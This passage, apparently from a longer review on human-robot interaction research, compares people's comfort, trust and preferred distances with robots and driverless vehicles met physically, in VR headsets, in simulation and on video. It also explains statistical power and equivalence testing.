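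The distance ratings also don't fully fit the idea that distances look shorter in a headset. Shrunken distances explain the ratings near the ideal distance, but not the rating at 4.5 metres. If the virtual drone at 4.5 metres looked 3.6 metres away, the headset group should have rated it 32, as the other group rated the real drone at 3.6 metres. They rated it 55, which put it further beyond the ideal distance than the group in the room put the real drone, even at 4.5 metres.

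That doesn't prove the virtual drone was more unsettling. Each setting had different participants, who may have used the scales differently. The question also asked about discomfort in general and didn't mention the drone, so a heavy headset could have raised the answers. Reported stress hardly differed between the settings. During the approach, it was 4.4 out of 10 in the room and 4.5 in the headset. Some people in the headset said they weren't afraid because the drone was virtual, but some in the room also said they weren't afraid, because it was an experiment.

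The humanoid experiments gave conflicting results on discomfort. Li's participants found the virtual robot more discomforting than the physical one, as the second explanation predicts, but perhaps partly because it seemed too close. In the experiment by Herzog and colleagues, people kept the virtual robot further away and misjudged its position without reporting more discomfort, which looks more like misperceived distance. However, they also kept the largest virtual robot further away than the smaller ones without reporting more discomfort, so the ratings may have been too coarse to detect discomfort that affected the distance they chose.

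People also leave extra room in virtual reality when there is no robot. In *Mutual collision avoidance during walking in real and collaborative virtual environments* (2018), pairs of people walked past each other in a real room and in a matching virtual one, and they kept farther apart in the virtual room. An odd-looking robot cannot explain the difference, though each person saw the other as a virtual figure.

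Misperceived distance probably accounts for some of the extra space, but not for all the differences in how people feel. To separate the effect of misperceived distance from that of the robot itself, researchers could adjust the display's optics, as Zhu and colleagues did, while keeping the robot the same, and see whether people's preferred distance changes with their distance estimates. They could then keep the optics fixed and change the robot's appearance or movement.

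### Could one correction factor repair the distances?

If shrunken distances were the only problem, a designer could correct for them by multiplying every distance measured in the headset by the same number. In the worked example that number is 0.83, which converts 1.8 metres back to 1.5.

This would be valuable because researchers already build models from such data. Malm and Raimer (2026) had 69 people in Sweden and Vietnam meet a virtual drone in augmented reality, which approached from 21 angles, and used their answers to model the distance people prefer in each direction. If augmented reality stretches all these distances in the same proportion, the modeled distances are correct relative to one another, and dividing them all by a single factor would correct the model.

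A factor for converting headset distances to physical ones may work at one distance but not at another. Suppose people choose 1.8 metres in the headset and 1.5 metres in the room. The headset might increase every distance by a fifth, as misperceiving distance would, or it might add a fixed 30 centimetres, perhaps because people want a little more room around anything unfamiliar. The table shows the physical distance each rule implies.

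| Distance chosen in the headset | Physical distance if the headset adds a fifth | Physical distance if the headset adds 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 0.75 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.8 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 2.7 m |

Researchers cannot distinguish between the rules using physical tests at 1.5 metres. They would need to test both a robot that people allow very close and one they keep well away. If the factor from one robot gives the wrong distance for the other, a single factor is not enough.

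The factor also depends on the equipment. It differs even between the Quest and the Quest 2, and may have to work in the other direction on an ordinary screen. Guzsvinecz, Szűcs and Perge (2025), in *How Egocentric Distance Estimation Changes in Virtual Environments*, asked people to judge distances from 25 to 160 centimetres. They mostly underestimated the distances in a Gear VR headset, but judged them accurately or overestimated them on a desktop display. People could therefore prefer a different clearance from a robot in a headset than on a screen, even if they feel the same about the robot.

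*Virtual reality check*, by Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, compared a robot in virtual reality, on a screen and in the physical world. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, by Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), reports that the distances people kept from that robot differed at first but converged over time. If so, a correction factor calculated from people's first encounter would overcorrect their later answers. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement at the end of a session.

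An unnecessary correction is likely to be worse than a missing one. If people keep a greater distance in the headset than in the room and nobody corrects for it, the robot stays 30 centimetres further away than it needs to, which wastes space and may make it useless in a narrow corridor. But if people would choose 1.8 metres in both settings, a designer who applies the Quest 2 factor of 0.8 would let the robot come to 1.44 metres, 36 centimetres closer than people want. The same mistake would be more serious for the passing distance of a heavy industrial vehicle. And if people come closer to a virtual robot than to a physical one, the correction goes in the wrong direction. In the pilot study by Grzeskowiak and colleagues, participants kept 1.03 metres from the virtual robot and 1.39 metres from the physical one, but the correction would reduce the 1.03 metres to 0.82.

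## Factory workers beside a heavy driverless vehicle

Most automated guided vehicles, the driverless trucks that move goods around factories and warehouses, can carry 1 to 8 tonnes and travel at up to 2 or 3 metres per second. Safety standards cover how these vehicles avoid hitting people, but not how threatened a worker feels as one goes by. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues had the same ten workers encounter such a vehicle both in reality and in a simulation viewed through a headset.

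### Three paths around a standing worker

The vehicle was an order picker, a truck that warehouse staff use to collect goods from shelves. The researchers had modified it to drive itself. The workers assembled trucks or drove forklifts at Still, the Hamburg company that makes the order picker. Half of them were 50 or older, and four had worked a lot with driverless vehicles.

Each worker stood still while the vehicle drove straight towards them at up to 1.6 metres per second. It then slowed to 0.8 metres per second, flashed an amber light and swerved around them. The aggressive path kept only the smallest permissible safety distances, the calm path left generous room, and the medium path lay between the two. The virtual vehicle behaved and signalled in much the same way, with realistic driving sounds.

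During each run, the worker held a controller with a pressure-sensitive trigger and squeezed it harder the more threatened they felt. The software recorded the pressure T on a scale from 0 (fully relaxed) to 1 (the greatest risk), along with s, the distance the vehicle had travelled. The threat score is the area under the curve of pressure against distance:

threat = ∫ T(s) ds

If s is in metres, a worker who squeezes halfway while the vehicle covers 4 metres scores 2, and so does a worker who squeezes fully while it covers 2 metres. The score combines how strong the feeling was with how long it lasted, so a short fright can score the same as a longer, milder unease.

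After each run, the workers also rated the vehicle's path on a five-point scale from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary". The best score for a designer is around 3, because a 5 means the vehicle is wasting space.

### What the workers reported

The table gives the averages for the trigger. The number after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average.

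| Path | Setting | Runs in which workers used the trigger | Threat score | Seconds pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Reality | 75% | 2.0 ± 2.0 | 3.8 ± 3.7 |
| Aggressive | Headset | 90% | 3.5 ± 3.3 | 6.4 ± 4.8 |
| Medium | Reality | 50% | 0.7 ± 1.3 | 1.1 ± 2.3 |
| Medium | Headset | 40% | 0.6 ± 1.7 | 1.8 ± 3.4 |
| Calm | Reality | 20% | 0.7 ± 2.0 | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Calm | Headset | 30% | 0.9 ± 2.0 | 2.4 ± 4.7 |

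The aggressive path came out worst in both settings on every measure, including the safety ratings. A company deciding only whether to avoid that path would have made the right choice from the headset results alone.

The threat score on the aggressive path was 75% higher in the headset. Workers squeezed the trigger for about two thirds longer there, which accounts for nearly all of the difference, so they can't have been squeezing much harder. Beside the physical vehicle, they squeezed mostly as it began to swerve, while in the headset they reacted throughout the run. Perhaps they could see sooner that the physical vehicle was going to miss them. A designer with only the headset data would learn that the path is unpleasant but could easily miss which part of it to change.

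The threat scores do not show which of the other two paths, medium or calm, is better. In reality both scored 0.7. In the headset the calm path scored as more threatening, at 0.9 compared with 0.6 for the medium path. Yet in both settings workers used the trigger in fewer runs on the calm path than on the medium one.

A few nervous workers could explain this. If the averages count a run without a squeeze as zero, the physical runs in which someone squeezed averaged 1.4 on the medium path (0.7 divided by 0.5) and 3.5 on the calm path (0.7 divided by 0.2). With ten workers, the 20% of calm-path runs with a squeeze could come from just two people. The calm-path average of 0.7 may therefore come from one or two workers who felt a lot of threat, while most felt none.

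### An offset that changes with the path

The safety ratings put the three paths in the expected order in both settings, but they averaged 0.7 points lower in the headset than in reality. The gap was largest on the calm path, where the median was 3 in the headset and 4 in reality. On the medium path, the medians were similar, although some ratings were as low as 1 in the headset and as high as 5 in reality. On the aggressive path, the ratings were 1 or 2 in the headset and mostly 2 in reality.

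That one-point difference could change a design. A median of 3 suggests that the calm path is about right, so the company would keep it. If the median is 4, workers seem to find the path safer than necessary, and the company could let the vehicle pass closer to save floor space.

The trigger and rating results are both compatible with a headset that makes most encounters feel somewhat less safe. They seem to conflict on where the headset has the most effect, since the largest gap in threat was on the aggressive path, but each measure is insensitive at one end. Workers who feel safe leave the trigger alone whether they have just enough room or far too much, so the trigger cannot register a fall from 4 to 3 on the rating scale. A path rated 2 in reality can lose only one more point.

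Misjudged distance may partly explain why the vehicle seemed more threatening in the headset. When the workers compared the headset with reality directly, they tended to say that the vehicle seemed closer and a little faster in the headset. Misjudged distance could also make the difference in threat uneven across paths. In reality, threat was about the same on the calm and medium paths but almost three times as high on the aggressive one. If the headset makes the vehicle look slightly closer on every path, it should add a lot of threat where threat rises steeply from one path to the next and very little where it barely changes.

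The gap between headset and physical scores varies across behaviours, so a designer can't correct the headset results by subtracting one number from every score. This variation also matters for a reward model, which learns from the differences between behaviours.

### How much ten workers can show

Howey and colleagues report no significance tests and describe their findings as indicative. A rough calculation shows that even the largest difference, 1.5 on the aggressive path, is uncertain. If the standard deviations in the table describe ten workers, and the workers' threat scores in the two settings have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.6 lower in the headset to 3.6 higher. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were about 0.8 or more. On the calm path, the interval runs from about 1.2 lower to 1.6 higher, so the similar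 averages there are not good evidence that the settings agree.

The researchers also do not report which setting came first. If most workers started in the headset, getting used to the vehicle could by itself explain why the threat score was lower in physical reality.

However, the ratings, the trigger on the aggressive path and the direct comparisons all point the same way. Three workers also said in interviews that they felt less safe in virtual reality, although they always knew they were in no danger there. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all of this, but the evidence comes from the same ten people, so an unrepresentative group could have skewed every measure.

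Seven of the ten workers said in interviews that the results would transfer well to reality. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the workers rated the overall similarity of the two encounters at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (not at all similar). People may not notice a one-point shift in their own ratings, or may not think it matters.

The workers were also unusual in that they all worked for the company that makes the vehicle. They may trust the physical truck because they know how it is built, and they might not trust a virtual copy as much. Staff at a warehouse that has just bought its first driverless vehicles could show a smaller gap between the physical and virtual settings, or none.

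The participants also had no work to do during the experiment. A person who stands still, watches the vehicle arrive and expects it to swerve is in a much easier position than one who is carrying a box and hears it coming from behind. The vehicle drove at the same speed on every path, so the experiment can't show whether the headset changes how people judge speed and distance together.

### The distance workers chose for themselves

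Howey and colleagues report that workers preferred a passing distance of 1.5 to 2 metres, both among the three paths and in those they designed. To design a path, they used the controller to place virtual copies of the vehicle where it should start to turn, pass and return. The software drew the path on the virtual floor, and the workers could test and change it as often as they liked. Most wanted the vehicle to pass at about the same distance as on the medium path but start swerving as early as on the calm one.

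The workers' preference for an early swerve fits what they did with the physical vehicle, when they squeezed the trigger mostly at the start of the manoeuvre. The passing distance they chose is harder to interpret because they designed their paths only in virtual reality, where physical safety limits would not restrict their choices. If the vehicle looked closer in the headset than it would in reality, the workers may have asked for more room than they would want beside the physical vehicle. The researchers did not test this by running the physical vehicle along these paths.

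The researchers' plan of the three paths shows distance from the person to the centre of the vehicle. If the preferred distance of 1.5 to 2 metres is measured the same way, a vehicle 80 centimetres wide would leave 1.1 to 1.6 metres between its side and the worker. A designer who treated the preferred distance as free space would then set the vehicle 40 centimetres further away than the workers asked.

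### What it means when nobody presses

A continuous measure can record a moment of fear that a person has partly forgotten by the time they fill in a questionnaire, but only if they remember to use it. In Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn's *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions*, 28 people carried a small box with a slider, marked with a happy face at one end and a sad face at the other, while a human-sized robot moved around them in a mock living room. Most forgot about the slider after the first task, and the researchers considered only seven people's data very reliable.

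Those seven show why the method is still useful. Two of them moved the slider towards the sad face when the robot passed behind them, though they showed no visible discomfort on the video. But the slider also gave a false reading when one man opened a pen and his finger moved with his arm.

An unused trigger can therefore mean that a worker felt safe, forgot about the trigger or was too busy watching the vehicle. Forgetting is less likely when people have nothing else to do, as in the vehicle experiment. Distraction is harder to rule out, because a real heavy vehicle may hold workers' attention more firmly than a simulated one, so they may squeeze the trigger less in reality even if they feel no safer. However, the lower safety ratings in the headset suggest that distraction isn't the whole explanation, since workers gave them after the vehicle had gone.

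Other experiments give mixed evidence on continuous measures. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reviews two that used automated-driving simulators. In one, separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing. In the other, the peak force of people's finger presses corresponded well with the risk they reported after each event. For a designer looking for the worst moment of an encounter, the peak may be a better measure than the area under the curve, because a long, light squeeze can increase the area without raising the peak.

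### Working beside a robot arm

Experiments with industrial robot arms give less reason to expect that a virtual machine will seem more threatening than a physical one. In *Assessing the Acceptability of Human-Robot Co-Presence on Assembly Lines*, Weistroffer and colleagues (2014) asked operators from the car industry to work beside a robot, both physically and in virtual reality. The operators' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between the two settings, but their heart rate and skin conductance increased significantly only beside the physical robot.

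The researchers conclude that virtual reality suits preliminary questionnaires but cannot replace physical tests of bodily stress. The conclusion about bodily stress needs some care, because an increase can be significant in one setting and just miss significance in the other even when the two increases are nearly the same size. Researchers have to test the difference between the increases directly.

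*New Challenges for Human-Robot Collaboration in an Industrial Context* (Coupeté, Weistroffer and colleagues, 2016) appears to describe the same experiment. The robot ran a roller along the edge of a sealing sheet on car doors, a job that can injure human wrists, while the operator did other work next to it. Operators preferred the robot further away in both virtual and physical settings, so their ranking of the two layouts held in physical reality. But they accepted the virtual robot more readily than the physical one, the opposite of the result for the vehicle. They also felt less constrained and made less physical effort in virtual reality, which may partly explain their greater acceptance.

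Legler, Trezl and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional Experience in Human–Robot Collaboration*, compared 40 people who did a task in a virtual reality headset with 25 who had done the same task beside a physical robot in an earlier experiment. The robot, a large arm for heavy loads, brought a car's front axle carrier, and the person fitted eight small parts to it. Afterwards, participants rated their anxiety from 0 to 100, their trust in the robot from 1 to 7 and their willingness to use it from 1 to 5.

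| Situation | Anxiety, headset | Anxiety, reality | Trust, headset | Trust, reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot not moving | 32.0 | 30.7 | 5.32 | 5.21 |
| Robot delivers the part, person stands back | 26.8 | 27.5 | 5.92 | 5.90 |
| Person hears the robot fail | 40.6 | 29.9 | 4.49 | 5.29 |

During ordinary work, the averages were almost the same. The researchers tested whether they matched by calculating Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no difference predicted the data about twice as well as that of a small difference for anxiety and trust, and 1.7 times as well for willingness to use the robot, which is only weak evidence of a match.

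The settings diverged when people heard what sounded like a broken compressed-air cylinder. Anxiety was then about 11 points higher in the headset than in the physical workshop, and trust was 0.8 points lower. This looks like the result with the vehicle, where the most threatening path produced the largest gap in the threat score. But the noise came at different moments in the two settings. In the headset, people heard it as they fitted the first part, so they may have thought they caused it. In the physical workshop, they heard it when the robot arrived, and they could also see the experimenter, which may have reassured them. The Bayes factors gave only slight evidence of a difference between the settings.

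Every 10 seconds, people also said aloud how aroused they felt. With the physical robot, arousal rose as the robot first approached, but in the headset it did not. In questionnaires at the end of the same task, people reported almost equal anxiety in both settings. A comparison based only on questionnaires given afterwards would miss the early difference, because someone can be startled by a physical robot, get used to it within a minute and then report the same calm as a person who was never startled.

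Legler and colleagues also used the headset for situations too dangerous to stage. Half of the participants experienced a virtual collision with the arm unless they stepped out of its way, and the other half heard the broken cylinder. The collision did not cause significantly more anxiety than the noise (medians of 39 and 44). Participants may have feared the collision less because they knew it could not hurt, or because they saw the arm coming and had time to prepare. No physical experiment can settle this, because researchers are not allowed to let a heavy robot hit a volunteer, so they cannot check the simulation in the situations where they need it most.

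In Schöner, Birkle and Wagner-Hartl's *Emotional and Psychophysiological Reactions While Performing a Collaborative Task* (2025), 46 people did a screwing task with a small industrial robot. Half worked with the physical robot, and half wore a headset showing a virtual robot that reproduced its exact movements. As in earlier work, the headset group found the interaction significantly more pleasant, although they reported more effort, possibly because the controllers were unfamiliar. One measure of skin conductance tended to be higher in the physical group (p = 0.059).

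The direction of the error may depend on the machine and on what people are doing. An arm bolted to the floor has a limited reach, and a person busy with screws has little reason to keep estimating how far away it is. When a vehicle drives straight at someone, distance is the main thing they have to judge, so a headset that distorts distance should cause larger errors. The studies also asked different questions. Howey and colleagues asked about threat, while Schöner and colleagues asked how pleasant the interaction was, and a novel virtual workshop can be pleasant for reasons unrelated to the robot. Researchers could separate the effect of the machine from that of the activity by giving the workers in the vehicle experiment something to assemble. If the vehicle then no longer seemed more threatening in the headset, idle watching would be a more likely cause than the vehicle itself.

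## Trust and comfort with a mobile robot in person, in simulation and on video

Someone who only watches a robot may judge it differently from someone who has to walk or work with it. Experiments often change both the person's involvement and the setting, physical or simulated, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) varied them separately in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*. They had 160 people, in four groups of 40, judge the same wheeled robot. One group met it in a laboratory. Another used a keyboard to steer a character through a copy of the laboratory in a web browser. The other two groups watched first-person videos, one of the real encounters and the other of the simulated ones.

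### Four ways to meet one robot

In the first task, people followed the robot along a four-part route between obstacles. In the second, the robot led them to four pictures. At each picture it asked them to count certain objects, drove away while they counted, and came back towards them when they had finished. People rated the robot's competence and the discomfort it caused from 1 to 7. They also rated its *social information processing*, or how well it seemed to read people, from 1 to 5, using statements such as that the robot "can figure out what people think".

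| Group | Competence, following task | Competence, picture task | Social information processing, following task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, took part | 4.65 | 5.59 | 2.11 |
| Real robot, watched video | 5.05 | about 5.29 | about 2.35 |
| Simulated robot, took part | 4.55 (both simulation groups) | about 5.53 | 2.60 |
| Simulated robot, watched video | 4.55 (both simulation groups) | 5.11 | 2.53 |

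The values marked "about" are worked out from the averages that Tsoi and colleagues give for pairs of groups.

On the task of following a robot, participants rated the real robot's competence at 4.85 and the simulated robot's at 4.55, a small but significant difference (p = 0.04). The 4.85 averages ratings from people who followed the robot in the laboratory and people who watched a video of it. Those who followed it rated it 4.65, only 0.1 above the simulation average, so most of the difference comes from people who watched the video.

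The clearest difference between the laboratory and the simulation was in social information processing. People who followed the robot in the simulation rated it 0.49 points higher than those who followed it in person, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations (p = 0.008). Tsoi and colleagues suggest that the simulated character may have influenced the ratings, because it behaved much more simply than a person can. This simpler behavior may have made the robot seem better at understanding people. Both averages were below the middle of the scale, so neither group, on average, thought the robot understood them well.

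Discomfort matters most to a designer who has to decide how a robot should move near people. Neither the setting nor taking part had a significant main effect on it, meaning an effect averaged over the other factor. Two differences came close to significance, in opposite directions. On the following task, discomfort averaged 2.17 in person and 2.47 among people who watched the simulation on video (p = 0.06). On the picture task, it averaged 2.06 in person and 1.71 among people who watched the real robot on video (p = 0.06). The 95% confidence interval for the picture-task difference runs from roughly zero to 0.7 points, so video ratings could modestly understate discomfort in person. This may be because the robot kept driving back towards the people in the room, while nothing approached the viewers.

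The laboratory group differed from the others in recruitment and sound as well as physical presence. Tsoi and colleagues recruited these people locally, through flyers and word of mouth, and found everyone else on an online platform. The simulation and the videos also had no sound. Comparing the two video groups is fairer because both consisted of online participants who watched silent clips, and they differed in social information processing by only about 0.18 points. The larger difference of 0.49 may therefore be partly due to physical presence, sound or the kind of person who volunteers for a laboratory experiment.

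The controls may have affected the ratings too. People in the simulation rated their effort at 3.53 out of 7, compared with 1.98 in the laboratory, although the tasks were the same. Frustration was also higher in the two simulation groups than in the two real-robot groups (2.21 and 1.68). People struggling with a keyboard may partly blame the robot.

Some of the significant results could also be due to chance. Tsoi and colleagues compared the laboratory group with three other groups on four measures in two tasks, which makes 24 comparisons. If there were no real differences, about one comparison would be expected to reach the 5% level, and four did. Even the strongest of these results, for social information processing, would not remain significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

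### Watching a robot and taking part

Taking part lowered the robot's competence ratings in one task and raised them in the other. People who watched the real robot lead someone else gave it higher competence ratings than people who followed it themselves did (5.05 and 4.65). On the picture task, people who took part gave the higher ratings, averaging 5.56 compared with 5.20 for viewers.

An earlier experiment by Tsoi's group also used a following task, with a different robot in simulation, and viewers again gave the higher competence ratings. The task may explain the pattern. A follower has to match the robot's pace and notices when it hesitates, while a viewer mostly sees that the robot reaches its goal. In the picture task, the robot's guidance was useful only to the person counting. Whatever the reason, a fixed correction would fail for video ratings, as it did for the factory vehicle.

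*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes a study in which online participants watched videos of a robot leading a person and rated how competent they believed that person found the robot. Each participant saw ten original robot behaviours and ten altered ones, all filmed from above. Overrating both versions equally would not affect the comparison between them, but viewers may overlook a fault that only the person following the robot would feel, such as an awkward change of speed. An alteration that fixes the fault would then seem to make no difference.

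Researchers can isolate the effect of the setting by having all participants watch a robot instead of taking part in the interaction. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021), 120 people watched an actor talk with Roboy, a child-sized humanoid, for about four and a half minutes. Some watched live, and others watched a recording of the same scene in a headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The cameras were placed where the live audience sat, and the actor had rehearsed until he could repeat the scene almost exactly.

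How close and direct the scene felt depended strongly on the display, with average ratings of 4.88 out of 7 for the live scene, 4.48 in the headset, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 on the ordinary screen. People's opinions of the robot changed much less. The four groups did not differ significantly in how eerie or likeable they found it, or in whether they would buy one. They did differ in how human it seemed. The headset group gave the lowest score (2.91, compared with 3.53 live), even though the headset came closest to the live scene in directness. As with presence questionnaires, a more vivid experience did not guarantee judgments closer to those made in person.

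These results suggest that the display matters little when people watch a robot talk to somebody else. They may not apply to a robot that drives towards the person judging it, because Roboy stayed on a stool. Mara and colleagues also point out that they designed the experiment to detect only medium to large effects.

### Whether two designs differ by the same amount

Designers need a simulation with relative validity to compare versions of a robot. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) tested relative validity by accident in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, when two effects they had found online did not reappear in the laboratory.

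The researchers studied *mind perception*, or how much people credit a robot with abilities such as feeling pain or having goals. In the first online experiment, 77 people saw a picture of NAO, a small humanoid, with a text suggesting that it had either more or less of a mind. In the second, 62 people watched videos of NAO playing a puzzle game. It nodded, waved, varied its phrases and said "we" in one version but not in the other. Both the text and the behaviour changed mind perception by about 0.8 standard deviations. When 99 students then played the game with the physical robot, neither the text nor the behaviour had a significant effect.

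The claim in the paper's subtitle, that both influence mind perception "in Virtual but not Real-World Environments", is stronger than the evidence. On the five-point scale, the sociable robot scored 0.60 points higher than the other version on video and 0.19 points higher in person. However, the effect of behaviour did not differ significantly between the two settings (p = 0.107), and neither did the effect of the text (p = 0.069). A rough 95% confidence interval for the drop in the effect of behaviour, calculated from the reported averages, runs from 0.9 points to slightly below zero, so the effect may have nearly vanished in the laboratory or not shrunk at all.

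If the drop is real, the physical robot may not be the cause. The online participants were paid crowdworkers who watched for about five minutes, while the students took part for about 25 minutes and had a puzzle to solve. In the video experiment, 170 of the 232 people who finished the survey failed an attention check, so the analysis covered an unusually attentive minority. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that people who meet a robot in person have much more to base their opinion of it on, so any one feature matters less. People might likewise notice a robot taking a slightly wider curve around someone in a short clip but miss it in a busy corridor.

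Video may also blunt differences that people notice in person. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025), ten people judged a robot arm that moved a game piece at different speeds and with different pauses. In the room, they found the arm significantly more alive when it withdrew quickly, and more intelligent when it paused before lifting the piece. Neither effect was significant when the same people watched on video. This evidence is weak because the study had only ten participants and did not directly test the difference between the settings, but it is a reason not to assume that video always exaggerates such differences.

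A much larger experiment also found a bigger difference between designs in person than on video. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understood a mobile robot's signals, for instance that it was about to turn or had broken down. The robot used either coloured lights or a small humanoid mounted on top that spoke and gestured. The 97 people who watched videos online interpreted 65% of the signals correctly, while the 139 visitors who watched the physical robot in a Munich museum interpreted only 35% correctly. People understood the humanoid better than the lights overall, and accuracy fell more for the lights between the videos and the museum.

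A designer with only the online results would have chosen the right version but underestimated how badly the lights would do in person. The museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, from different angles and with more noise, while the online participants could replay the clips. These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of physical presence. But people who see a robot in a public building will also have to deal with noise and awkward angles.

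People who misread a robot may also misjudge how safe it is. A person may stay calm as a robot approaches if they understand that it is about to turn left, but step back if they missed the signal. Comfort ratings from a clear video could therefore be too favourable, because viewers understood the robot better than they would in person.

Schreiter and colleagues also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and colleagues as evidence that differences between physical and virtual robots can be subtle and depend on context. The mixed results here are consistent with this, and designers cannot draw a general rule from them about whether a simulation will enlarge or shrink the difference between two behaviours.

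### Equal trust scores

Experiments on trust also disagree. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares people guided through a repair by a physical robot with participants in an earlier online version. The physical robot received lower scores for trust and competence (4.87 compared with 5.74, p = 0.037), while scores for helpfulness did not differ significantly. This conflicts with Li's survey, in which people generally responded more favourably to robots in the room. But the physical task was harder, since people had to handle wires and remember spoken instructions, and they may have trusted the robot less because the work went less smoothly.

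Two other experiments found no significant difference in trust. Plomin and colleagues had a wheeled robot with a touchscreen guide people around a small art gallery. Ten people took the tour in a physical room, ten in a headset and ten on a screen with a gamepad. On a trust scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 83.9 in the room, 78.8 in the headset and 81.7 on the screen (p = 0.51). The researchers calculated that the test had only a 15.5% chance of detecting differences of the size they observed. They also gave the trust questionnaire little weight in their conclusions because answers to its different items were not very consistent with one another.

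The second measure of trust was distance, on the theory that people stay closer to a robot they trust. On the way to the first painting, people followed the robot at 0.74 metres in the room, 0.98 metres in the headset and 1.98 metres on the screen. But two people in the screen group said they had stood back to fit the painting and the robot into view. Six of the ten had also never used a gamepad, and their distances varied more. The large distance on the screen may therefore not reflect how much people trusted the robot.

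The second experiment, by Dallas and colleagues, shows that people can have different attitudes despite equal trust scores. With the help of patrolling robots, 28 participants had to stop intruders from hacking computer servers in two university buildings and release heat before the servers overheated. Half did this on foot in the physical buildings, and half in a copy of the buildings on a screen. Everyone completed three 15-minute rounds.

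Trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.66), nor did performance, situational awareness or sense of presence. But in interviews, people who had worked with the physical robots tended to describe them as limited tools. One called them "glorified security cameras" and another compared them to pagers. People in the simulation more often called the robots assistants or teammates, even when they complained about them.

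The two groups also gave different reasons for trusting the robots. Some people in the physical buildings said they trusted the robots partly because they shared a room with them, but still wanted to see the intruders for themselves. People in the simulation trusted the robots because their alerts had been accurate. The experiment did not test the effect of false alarms, but if these reasons are right, a few false alarms might damage trust more in the simulation than in the buildings, although the two groups began with similar scores.

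People's strategies also differed. Most people stayed in a monitoring room and watched the robots' cameras when they were in the real buildings, but more people patrolled in the simulation. Walking between buildings was tiring in reality but not on a screen, so this difference may have had little to do with the robots. Participants in the simulation also complained that their character was too slow, although the researchers had matched its speed to each person's walking pace, and some patrolled so that they would not arrive too late.

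The choice of strategy could in turn explain how people described the robots, since someone who spends the session watching camera feeds has good reason to think of the robots as cameras. The analysis of the interviews could also be biased, because the two researchers who sorted the answers into themes knew which group each person was in. They expected to examine differences between the settings, and they analysed all the interviews from the buildings first.

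### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

As with the anxiety ratings on the balconies, a non-significant result may mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that psychologists often confuse the two. He searched one psychology journal for the phrase "no effect" and found it in 108 articles, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

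The security experiment shows how much a small study can miss. Suppose that researchers compare the average trust of two groups of 14 people:

1. By chance alone, the difference between two such averages varies with a standard error of √(2/14), or 0.38 standard deviations of the trust scores.
2. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 2.06 times as large as that, or 0.78 standard deviations.
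3. To have an 80% chance of observing such a difference, the true difference must be larger still, at about 1.1 standard deviations.

This 80% chance is the test's *power*, the probability that it finds a difference of a given size. A true difference of 1.1 standard deviations would be very large for this kind of research. In the experiment by Tsoi and colleagues, the largest difference between the laboratory and the simulation was 0.60 standard deviations. A test with two groups of 14 would detect a difference of that size only about a third of the time.

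Plomin and colleagues used a looser threshold for significance, p below 0.20, when they compared the room with the headset, so that they would miss fewer differences. They found no significant differences at the five paintings and treated this as a clear sign that the settings gave similar results. But with ten people per group, even this test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. At the last painting, people wearing the headset stood on average 1 centimetre further from the robot than people in the room, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 24 centimetres further away to 22 centimetres closer.

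An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is too large to ignore, and the data have to rule this out. The version that Lakens recommends consists of two one-sided tests. The trust scores from the gallery can serve as an example:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose they choose 10 points on the trust scale.
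2. They calculate the difference between the averages and its standard error. Trust was 5.1 points higher in the room than in the headset. The standard error is √(12.50²/10 + 8.45²/10), or 4.8 points, where 12.50 and 8.45 are the standard deviations of the two groups.
3. They test whether trust could be 10 or more points *lower* in the room. The observed difference is 15.1 points away from that limit, or 3.2 standard errors. This gives p = 0.003, so they can rule it out.
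4. They test whether trust could be 10 or more points *higher* in the room. The observed difference is only 4.9 points away from that limit, or 1.0 standard errors. This gives p = 0.16, so they cannot rule it out.
5. They may claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05. Here one is not, so the claim fails.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. It runs from about 3 points lower to 13 points higher in the room, which is beyond the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end. Simeonov and colleagues set a stricter standard when they used 95% intervals for the balconies.)

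A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to fall within the equivalence margin. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a margin of 10 points, using invented intervals and, for simplicity, the same interval for both tests.

| Interval for the difference in trust | Significantly different? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| -4 to 5 | No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter |
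| 1 to 7 | Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
| 4 to 16 | Yes | No | There is a difference, and it may matter |
| -3 to 13 | No | No | The experiment cannot settle the question |

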